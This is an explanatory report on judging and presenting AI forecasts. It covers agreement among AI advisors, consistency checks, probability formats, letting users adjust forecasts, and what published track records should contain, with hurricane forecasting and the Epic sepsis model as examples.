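*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested whether a forecast is safe to rely on when several AIs give similar answers. It used the archive of iPulse AI, an investment research platform whose seven AI advisors approach a question from different perspectives but all run on Google's Gemini models. Ramdowar compared their forecasts of price changes over roughly three months with 928 outcomes for 232 assets, mostly shares.

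The average forecast was closer to the outcome when the advisors agreed. Ramdowar then scored a competing forecast that ignores the advisors and always predicts no change in price. The table divides the outcomes into four equal groups by how much the advisors disagreed, and gives errors in percentage points.

| Disagreement among advisors | Average error of the advisors' forecast | Average error of "no change" |
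|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Second | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Third | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Highest | 21.1 | 21.2 |

The errors of the "no change" forecast, which uses none of the advisors' judgment, rose in almost the same way. The advisors agreed mainly about assets with calm prices, and anyone's forecast for a calm asset is likely to be close. A user could have identified those assets more simply by looking at past prices. In the quarter of cases with the steadiest prices, the advisors' average error was 8.0 points, lower than when cases were selected by agreement, though most of that advantage came from the first of the four forecasting rounds.

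Overall, the advisors' average error was 15.2 points, compared with 15.0 for predicting "no change", so there was little sign of skill that their agreement could reflect. Most of their forecasts were within a few points of zero, so their errors would have been close to those of "no change" whatever happened. Agreement might be more informative among better forecasters.

Agreement about direction was no more reliable. When at least six of the seven advisors expected a price to move the same way, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 54% for the majority when fewer agreed.

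The data come from the platform, which Ramdowar founded, and outsiders can't fully reproduce the results because the price records aren't public. The findings don't make the product look good, so commercial interest is less likely to have shaped them. A bigger limitation is that the four rounds of forecasts overlapped and covered only a few months of market history.

### Why AIs can be wrong together

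Agreement is strong evidence only if the advisors would make different mistakes. Suppose three AIs each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three will be right on 51.2% of questions and all three wrong on 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time.

Now suppose that on one question in ten, all three AIs rely on the same misleading article and get the answer wrong. On the rest, their errors are independent and each is right 89% of the time, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. They now agree more often, with all three right on 63% of questions and all three wrong on 10%. But when they agree, they are right only 86% of the time. A user who knew only that each AI was right 80% of the time couldn't tell these two situations apart.

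AI models share much of their training data, and their developers train them in similar ways. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98% of them. Choosing more accurate models does not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more likely to share their mistakes.

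Shared mistakes are harder to measure in forecasting because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they have no bias in common. Spiro compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that they work almost like a single forecaster. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two forecasters give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, plus or minus independent random noise of about 15 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.92 because of the shared outcome. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared bias and uncertainty that no forecaster could avoid.

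Asking one model several times and averaging its answers can still help, because averaging removes some of the random variation between runs. In Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Averaging can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. To catch that kind of mistake, a user would do better to consult a source with different information, such as a market price or a local expert, than another chatbot. These studies didn't measure how strongly agreement among AIs sways users, so we don't know whether people allow for shared mistakes.

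### Checks that need no outcome

Some forecasting errors can be spotted before the outcome is known. If an AI gives Saturday evening a 70% chance of being dry and, in a separate conversation, a 40% chance of being wet, the two add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. If the AI would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the evening is dry and 40p for one worth £1 if it is wet, a trader could sell it both for £1.10, pay out £1 whatever the weather, and keep 10p.

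Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The negation check requires the chances of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires that an event is never more likely than something it implies, so heavy rain can't be more likely than rain. Under the conditional check, a 20% chance of a storm and a 50% chance of cancellation if there is one must give a 10% chance of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions, with errors at least as large as the one in the example above.

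Forecasts must be consistent to be perfectly accurate, because the true chances of dry and wet weather add up to 100%. Changing the inconsistent forecasts of 70% dry and 40% wet to 65% and 35% lowers their combined squared error by 0.005 whether or not it rains. But the change doesn't always improve both forecasts, since 70% was better than 65% if the evening turns out dry.

Consistent forecasts can still be very inaccurate. An AI that gives every evening a 1% chance of being dry and a 99% chance of being wet passes the negation check. So does one that answers 50% to everything, though it would fail the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may partly explain why some checks are more informative than others. Across the forecasters that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested on prediction-platform questions, inconsistency on the conditional check correlated at 0.92 with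 the Brier score. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, where forecasters who did better on the check tended to be less accurate.

In newer tests, the more consistent models also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances of movements in share prices and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning from each model by exploiting contradictions in its forecasts. The guaranteed winnings ranged from 0.2p to 20p for every £1 staked, and the models ranked in nearly the same order for consistency as for accuracy, measured by Brier score. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the contradictions ten times as large. Users can check a model's consistency by rewording a question and seeing whether the forecast changes.

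Making forecasts consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile their GPT-5.1 system's contradictory forecasts, the results were perfectly consistent but the Brier score got 4% worse. A model they trained for this task, which also read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. The gain seems to come mostly from identifying which of the conflicting forecasts had better evidence.

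These checks are most valuable for long-range questions, where a user can't wait for the outcome. Someone who asks an AI whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040 can ask in a separate conversation whether it will halve by 2035. If the AI gives the earlier date a higher chance, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. If it doesn't, the forecasts could still be wrong, since an AI that answered 7% to every question would also pass this test.

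## Ways of presenting a forecast and its error

Even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision if people misread it. An AI could present a 70% chance of a dry evening as "probably dry", as a percentage, as a picture or as a recommendation, and experiments show that the format can change what people do. Stating the probability usually improved decisions. People were also much more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts when they could adjust them, even slightly. But many people rejected a better forecaster even though they knew its average error.

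### Words or numbers

People react strongly to the words an AI uses to express confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study of language models, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases, as *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
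| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each is probably based on about 25 judgments. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, though the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is unlikely to be. People treated "I'm not sure" almost as a reason to ignore the answer, so it is a poor way to express a 60% forecast, which is uncertain but still better than a coin toss.

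Cautious wording can also make people reject right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. Showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions either, because people struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about.

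A number can also make people more confident than they should be. In the experiment on AI verdicts about claims such as the one on tea bags, the certainty score was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Yet Sun reports that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the score was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. A percentage is more precise than "fairly sure", but it helps only if the AI's percentages track how often it is right.

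### What the percentage refers to

People can also misread a percentage when they aren't told what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. They could answer that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time tomorrow, or in 30% of the region.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose this answer, but only between a fifth and a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time tomorrow. A few people thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. The share of their lives that people had spent with such forecasts correlated only weakly (0.2) with choosing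 the right answer.

This confusion made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be for people to take one on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it referred to time, and 51% among those who thought it referred to the region.

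Misreading a probability can matter more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist then began saying that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, and patients seemed less anxious.

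An AI can avoid some of this confusion by naming the group of cases it means, such as "days like tomorrow". That is harder for a one-off event such as a treaty between the United States and China. For those events, the AI could report how often events happened when it gave them about the same chance. This would at least make clear what the percentage refers to, but none of these experiments tested it.

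### Adding a probability to a single value

Many weather forecasts give one temperature with no indication of how far off it might be. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) tested whether adding a probability improves decisions. In the first of three experiments, 304 psychology students each decided whether to salt a town's roads on 120 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night carried a $6,000 penalty, so salting paid on average whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

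Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some participants also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency such as "20 out of 100 days like this". Others saw a computer's recommendation on whether to salt. The table shows how much more each group could expect to lose per night than someone who followed the best strategy, and how much they trusted the forecasts on a five-point scale.

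| Forecast | Extra expected loss per night | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.82 |

Adding a percentage cut the extra loss by 32%, and adding a frequency cut it by 38%. Both raised trust. The difference between percentages and frequencies could be due to chance. The recommendation alone made no significant difference to losses or trust, although following it every time would have been the best strategy.

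Probabilities also helped when the temperature forecasts became less accurate. LeClerc doubled the forecasts' typical error, which made freezing more likely on many nights. On nights when salting was worth the cost, participants who saw probabilities salted more often after this change, while the others salted less. A 25% chance of freezing already allows for a drop to 30°F, whereas a forecast of 34°F seems wrong if that happens.

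These results come from the 150 participants in the analysis who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who saw the less accurate ones first, the format made no significant difference. Starting with less accurate forecasts may therefore cancel the benefit of stating probabilities.

Stated probabilities also made some people too relaxed about small risks. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only temperatures. Hardly anyone described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. The few who said they used a percentage as a cutoff set it at 31% on average, far above the 17% at which salting became worthwhile.

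LeClerc's third experiment combined the recommendation with a probability. Participants who saw both did better than those who saw only temperatures, with an expected cost of $1,034 or $1,054 a night compared with $1,121. LeClerc concludes that the combination is valuable, but no group saw a probability without a recommendation, so the experiment can't show what the recommendation added.

### The same forecast in four forms

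The concert organiser's AI could present its 70% forecast of a dry evening in any of these ways:

| Presentation | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| "Saturday evening will probably be dry." | Rain is unlikely, but the reader can't tell whether its chance is 30% or 5%. |
| "There is a 70% chance that Saturday evening will be dry." | It will be dry, or it will be dry for 70% of the evening. |
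| "Of 100 evenings with weather like this, 70 are dry and 30 are wet." | Dry weather is more likely, but rain wouldn't be surprising. |
| "There is a 30% chance of rain. If rain would cost you £10,000, a cover is worth up to £3,000." | A £1,000 cover is worth hiring, and a £4,000 one isn't. |

Researchers haven't tested these exact sentences against each other. Misreadings of the percentage, such as treating anything above 50% as a "yes", have the most evidence. The frequency makes the wet evenings explicit and identifies the kind of evening it refers to, but LeClerc found no clear advantage over a percentage in actual decisions.

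The sentence with the £3,000 limit is probably the most useful to the organiser, because it gives the result of a calculation that LeClerc's participants rarely did. It also lets the organiser check the reasoning, unlike a bare instruction to hire the cover. But the limit depends on the AI having an accurate figure for what rain would cost, and on the 30% being right.

### Pictures of the whole distribution

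A single probability is often not enough to describe an uncertain quantity, such as when a bus will arrive. Someone deciding when to leave home may want to know the chance of missing the bus for several departure times. A quantile dotplot places dots along a timeline to mark equally likely arrival times. With 50 dots, each represents a 2% chance. If three dots lie before minute eight, someone who reaches the stop at minute eight has a 6% chance of missing the bus.

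*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared ten ways of displaying a statistical model's forecasts of bus arrivals. Each of 408 people recruited online used one display for up to 40 decisions about when to go to the stop. They earned a bonus for using their time well and lost part of it if they waited at the stop or missed the bus. After each decision, they saw when the bus came.

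By the end, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than those of people who saw only a predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment worked nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public finds such curves confusing.

Simpler displays were less reliable. One gave a time in words, with an 85% chance that the bus would come then or later. People who used it did about as badly as those with no information about uncertainty. Versions that used 60% or 99% worked better. It isn't clear why 85% did worse than both, and some of the difference may be luck, since only about 40 people used each display. But any single cutoff will suit some decisions better than others, and users can choose their own cutoff with the dots.

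People also made worse decisions with ranges and smooth probability curves than with a display of 50 dots. Gaertig and Simmons found that adding a range can make people more willing to use an advisor's forecast, but the format that makes them more willing may not be the one that helps them use the forecast best.

The dots seem to have helped partly because people learned to use them. Those who saw only a predicted time hardly improved over the 40 decisions, while those with the best displays gained about 5 percentage points. Someone who sees a dotplot once, in a chatbot's answer about a house price, may not get the same benefit.

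### Letting people adjust the forecast

People may reject an algorithm partly because they can't intervene when they think it is wrong. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use one. Participants forecast either students' percentiles on a maths test or the rank of American states by number of airline passengers. They knew a statistical model's average error and chose whether their bonus would depend on its forecasts or their own. For some, choosing the model meant using its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

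| Task and participants | Allowed changes | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, 288 | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 | None | 47% |
| | Up to 5 ranks on each forecast | 75% |
| | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts | 77% |
| Maths scores, 816 | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
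| | Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | 68% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles raised use of the model almost as much as letting them adjust by up to ten, even though two percentiles is small compared with the model's average error of 17.5. People who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by only about five on average.

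A fourth experiment compared how accurate people were when they used the model's forecasts unchanged, adjusted them, or forecast alone. In the first round, 818 participants made ten forecasts of maths scores for a bonus, using an assigned method. They then chose a method for ten more. Those who used the model unchanged had an average error of 18.2 percentiles, and those who adjusted its forecasts by up to ten percentiles had an error of 17.9, a difference that could be chance. The error was 20.3 for people who could change the model's forecasts as much as they liked, and 24.5 for those who forecast alone. Because participants chose their own method, some of the gap may be due to careless forecasters choosing the less accurate methods.

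A rough calculation shows why it matters to limit how far people can adjust a model's forecasts. Suppose 47% of people use a model they can't change and the rest forecast alone. Given these errors, the average error across everyone is about 21.5 percentiles. If allowing limited adjustment raises use to 71%, the average falls to 19.8. If the same 71% use the model but can adjust it freely, the average stays at 21.5, because their changes add as much error as the wider use removes.

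Similarly, in the airline task, 77% of participants chose the option to change ten of the model's forecasts by any amount, but they did no better overall than those who couldn't change any. Limiting the size of each change was safer than limiting the number of changes.

Control also made people more tolerant of errors. In the fourth experiment, participants who had to use the model unchanged became less satisfied after learning how well it had done, but those who could adjust it did not. When participants chose a method for the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

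A tight limit on changes is a bad idea when people have information the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments improved forecasts, while their small ones were unnecessary. If a concert organiser knows that the headline act has just cancelled, a limit of ten people on changes to the attendance forecast would prevent her from correcting it enough. One remedy is to allow a large change only when the user can name the missing information, though these experiments didn't test that rule.

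They also did not test language models. Someone who argues with a chatbot until it gives a different probability is in effect adjusting the forecast without a limit, and unlimited adjustment reduced accuracy the most.

### Committing to an estimate first

Another way to give people a larger role is to ask for their own estimate before they see the AI's, which could keep them from accepting its answer without thinking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. When they could also ask an AI for advice, they almost stopped declining, and their confidence nearly doubled. Writing down an estimate or "I don't know" first would at least remind people how little they knew before the AI answered.

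People may abandon an answer even after writing it down. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered every question before talking to a language model, and most of those who disagreed with it in their first conversation still adopted its answer. The experiments had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show whether answering first reduced the number who switched.

Committing to a number first could also make people rely too little on a good forecaster. In the first experiment on maths scores, people who saw the model's forecasts while making their own stayed within about 8 percentiles of them on average. People who had to forecast without seeing them were 19 percentiles away. Seeing the model's forecasts improved people's accuracy because the model was better than they were. People who become attached to a number they wrote down first may lose some of that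 benefit.

The case for committing first is therefore strongest when users don't yet know how good the AI is, or when they have information it lacks. Committing first also creates a useful record, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. An organiser who writes down an attendance forecast before each concert can later compare those forecasts with the AI's, rather than rely on memory, which can easily make the organiser's own forecasts seem better than they were.

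### Putting the AI's error in context

An AI's average error means little without something to compare it with. Dzieżyk, Hetmańczuk and Traczyk (2020), in *Algorithm Aversion: Sensitivity to Interventions and the Relationship with Numeracy*, told 100 people that a statistical model's forecasts of Polish students' maths scores were off by about 20 percentiles. For each of 30 students, participants then chose between the model and their own judgment, and they chose the model only 33% of the time.

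People in a small pilot study were off by about 23 percentiles on the same kind of task. Participants who knew this might have seen that the model's error of 20 was better than people's. But the model's advantage was small, so participants who rejected it lost little accuracy.

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had participants run an imaginary bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order. In each of 30 rounds, participants entered an order, saw an inventory algorithm's recommendation, and chose between the two. One group also saw the algorithm's total profit so far beside their own.

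The group that saw both profits trusted the algorithm more at the end, rating it 4.84 out of 7, compared with 4.09 among people who saw only its recommendations. But they followed it in 48% of rounds, while the other group did so in 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also recruited this group four months after the others, so differences between the participants may have affected the results.

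Trust and use even moved in opposite directions in this experiment. When demand was harder to predict, people trusted the algorithm less (3.82 against 4.82) but followed it more often (48% against 38%). The higher use contradicts Dietvorst and Bharti's finding that uncertainty makes people return to their own judgment, though use in the unpredictable version fell over time. A company that tests a new display only by asking users how much they trust the AI could draw the wrong conclusion.

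Showing people the best achievable error might help them set a realistic target, but this idea is less well tested, and outside games of chance nobody knows what that error is. The most honest alternative is to show the error of the best available rival on the same cases. Calling that figure "the best achievable" would excuse mistakes that a better AI could avoid.

A plot of all the AI's past errors would let users see whether it is usually slightly wrong or occasionally very wrong. Dotplots have worked for bus times, which suggests that people could learn to read one. However, because of diminishing sensitivity to error, the plot might also lead people to choose a forecaster with several exact hits and overlook its larger misses.

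Showing the cost of each past error might prevent this. For the organiser who loses £5 on every meal too many or too few, the display could show a loss of £500 at every concert for one forecaster, and losses of either £0 or £1,500 for the other. It should also give the average losses, £500 and £750, because people may still favour the second forecaster for its £0 results.

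## What a published track record should contain

Sellers often sum up an AI's accuracy in a single figure, such as "90% accurate". Buyers can seldom tell which forecasts the seller counted, how hard they were or who checked the answers. A fuller track record would give them this information, but it is only worth publishing if knowing an AI's accuracy changes how people rely on it.

### Whether people respond to accuracy figures

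In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a machine-learning model's answer and could change their own. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others had read nothing about its accuracy. The model's answers were the same for everyone. After 20 of the 40 predictions, people saw their own score so far alongside the model's, which was 80%.

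Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the others. Figures of 60% and 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards, so it still had some influence when everyone had the same direct evidence about the model.

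After the feedback, people agreed with the model more often, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it get only 80% right. This was probably because only 3.4% of them had done as well as the model. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make some predictions themselves before they use a model, so that they can compare its performance with their own.

Two further experiments varied how well the model did in the first half. In one, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% right. Whether people had read "60%" or "90%" at the start still mattered after a score of 100%, but made no clear difference after a score of 55%. In the other, with 1,042 people, those who had seen the model do better followed it more often, whatever accuracy they had read about. It is sensible to follow a model more after seeing it do better, but twenty predictions is a small sample. A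 model that is right 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting 13 or fewer out of 20.

An accuracy figure can also raise trust when it shouldn't. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested how well people spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. People trusted the model more when they read any statement of its accuracy, even a claim of 50%, which guessing between two answers can achieve. When the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, the extra trust almost disappeared. A later experiment, in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found no significant rise in trust from an accuracy statement and written guidelines, so the effect isn't dependable.

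People seem to notice large differences in accuracy when they can see the results. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), each classifier that was right 97% of the time earned at least as much trust as any that was right 76% of the time, and those that were right 3% of the time earned the least. Accuracy affected trust more than the quality of the explanations did. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people a model's accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. Accuracy generally had more effect than confidence on whether people followed the model, especially once they had seen it perform.

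These experiments used classifiers rather than chatbots, and they tested the effect of a single accuracy figure, not a full track record. They show that such a figure can change how much people rely on a model, which is a good reason to make sure the figure isn't misleading.

### The parts of a useful record

Each part of a good record makes a particular kind of abuse harder.

| Part of the record | Abuse it prevents |
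|---|---|
| Every forecast, with a time stamp from before the outcome | Backdating forecasts or editing them afterwards |
| All questions, including unresolved and cancelled ones | Leaving out the failures |
| The system version, with the date of every change | Selling a new system on an older one's results |
| A baseline on the same questions | Looking skilful by answering easy questions |
| A calibration chart with the number of forecasts in each group | Hiding overconfidence behind a good average score |
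| An interval around the score | Presenting luck as skill |
| Results by subject and time horizon | Using success on tomorrow's weather to sell forecasts of next year's elections |
| The name of the scorer and the rules for deciding outcomes | Settling doubtful cases in the seller's favour |

Time stamps are most convincing when someone other than the seller keeps them. Backtests belong in a separate table because the system may have had access to the answers.

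A track record should include unresolved questions, because leaving them out can be misleading even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose an AI correctly gives each of 100 separate events a 20% chance of happening within a year. If the events are equally likely at any time of year, about ten will have happened after six months. The other 90 questions will still be open, because those events could happen later in the year. A record of only the resolved questions would show ten forecasts of 20% and ten events that happened, making this accurate forecaster look much worse than one that had said 90% every time.

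### A filled-in example

Here is a one-page record for Heron, an invented AI forecaster. To keep the page short, Heron uses only five different probabilities.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Heron 4.1, with no changes from 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
| Other versions entered | One, Heron 4.0, with its own page |
| Questions | 400 yes-or-no questions, chosen by an outside platform |
| Time stamps | Kept by the platform |
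| Status on 1 December 2026 | 320 resolved, 72 open, 8 cancelled |
| Scorer | The platform, under rules published with each question |
| Heron's Brier score | 0.169 |
| Baseline (past frequency) on the same questions | 0.204 |
| Heron's advantage over the baseline | 0.035 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.065) |
| The 110 questions with a market price | Heron 0.148, market 0.139 |
| Market's advantage over Heron | 0.009 (95% interval −0.017 to 0.035) |

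| Chance Heron gave | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| 30% | 60 | 21 | 35% |
| 50% | 40 | 19 | 48% |
| 70% | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 92% | 50 | 41 | 82% |

| Questions | Forecasts | Heron's Brier score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 110 | 0.140 | 0.205 |
| Transport | 90 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Politics | 120 | 0.211 | 0.206 |
| Up to 7 days ahead | 150 | 0.130 | 0.200 |
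| 8 to 30 days ahead | 110 | 0.190 | 0.206 |
| More than 30 days ahead | 60 | 0.230 | 0.210 |

Heron's seller could truthfully advertise "17% less squared error than past frequencies". That would undersell Heron to a concert organiser who wants to know about rain on Saturday, since it did much better than the baseline on weather and on short-range questions. But Heron did slightly worse than the baseline on politics and on questions more than 30 days ahead, so the same figure would mislead a campaign manager planning a year ahead. Those two shortfalls could be due to chance, but they give the manager no reason to pay for Heron.

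The long-range result is also the most likely to change. All 72 open questions were more than 30 days ahead, so more than half of Heron's long-range forecasts don't yet count towards its score.

In the calibration table, events that Heron gave a 92% chance happened 82% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly on 50 such forecasts only about 2% of the time, so until there is more evidence, the organiser should read Heron's "92%" as closer to 80%.

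### Hurricane forecasts and forecasting platforms

Weather services have published records like this for decades. The U.S. National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes a file of the errors in its individual forecasts of Atlantic storms' tracks and intensity, going back to 1970. The file covers the same cases as two simple baseline models, which base their forecasts on how past storms behaved and what the current storm has been doing.

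The centre also publishes a report each year on its own forecasts and on the models its forecasters consult. For 2024, Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, counted 347 official Atlantic forecasts and reported record track accuracy at every time horizon. The results for 2025 were mixed, which a single overall score would have hidden. According to CIRA's *New Publication*, a research institute's summary of that year's report, track forecasts beat the 2020–2024 average at every horizon, but intensity forecasts suffered in a difficult season.

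The same split matters for AI models. In the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's model and the European Centre's AI model both had smaller track errors than the official forecast, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). But the European AI model showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity. A coastal town that chose it for its accuracy on storm tracks could have known roughly where a storm would land and been badly wrong about its strength.

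Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model still had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also reports that the model beat the official forecasts. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. The official forecasters also use AI models as guidance. They began during the 2025 season, after the centre tested the models with its partners, according to a National Weather Service interview.

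The Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts, which would be a weakness if outsiders couldn't check the data. In *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, Britain's Met Office checks its own forecasts against storm positions reported by centres in Tokyo, Hawaii and Miami.

Forecasting platforms do something similar for questions about politics, economics and technology. Metaculus records when each forecast was made, publishes calibration charts and scores for resolved questions, and shows intervals and question counts on its AI leaderboard. Readers can use the counts to spot a high average based on few questions. Metaculus writes the questions and decides the outcomes, so a company that enters an AI can't do either. However, Metaculus chooses questions it can settle clearly, so even a long record there may not cover what a particular buyer wants to know.

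### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals want to catch it early. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, built a statistical model that estimates each patient's risk. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, so outsiders had little chance to examine it.

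Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC, which measures how well it separates stays with sepsis from those without, was 63%. Guessing would score 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

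One of the researchers, quoted in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. A record that stated how Epic decided who had sepsis, and when it began, would have let hospitals spot the problem before they installed the model.

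Later research suggests that no single figure would have been right for every hospital. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of the model's performance at nine hospitals, based on more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, though such hospitals particularly need a good warning system.

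Epic released a revised model later in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The 63% figure is for the older version, so it shouldn't be quoted as the current model's accuracy. A hospital considering the new version needs new results, preferably from tests on its own patients by someone other than Epic.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require accuracy information for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants, creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending. Under Article 15, a system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics developers used to measure it. Under Article 13, they must also describe the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could change it. Neither article requires a baseline or a list of past forecasts.

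These duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

The United States is removing a similar requirement. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. They include who paid for the tool, its known limits, how the developer validated it and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). They also cover external validation, the kind of test that exposed the Epic model's weakness (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes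 to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking*, 2026).

The government finalised a rule in October 2026 that eliminates these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). When officials proposed the change, they said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal.

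The experiments show that accuracy figures influence people, but not that hospitals choose better tools or treat patients better because of them, so they don't settle this dispute. Lack of proof after less than two years is weak evidence that the cards were useless. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though small ones may have little power to insist.

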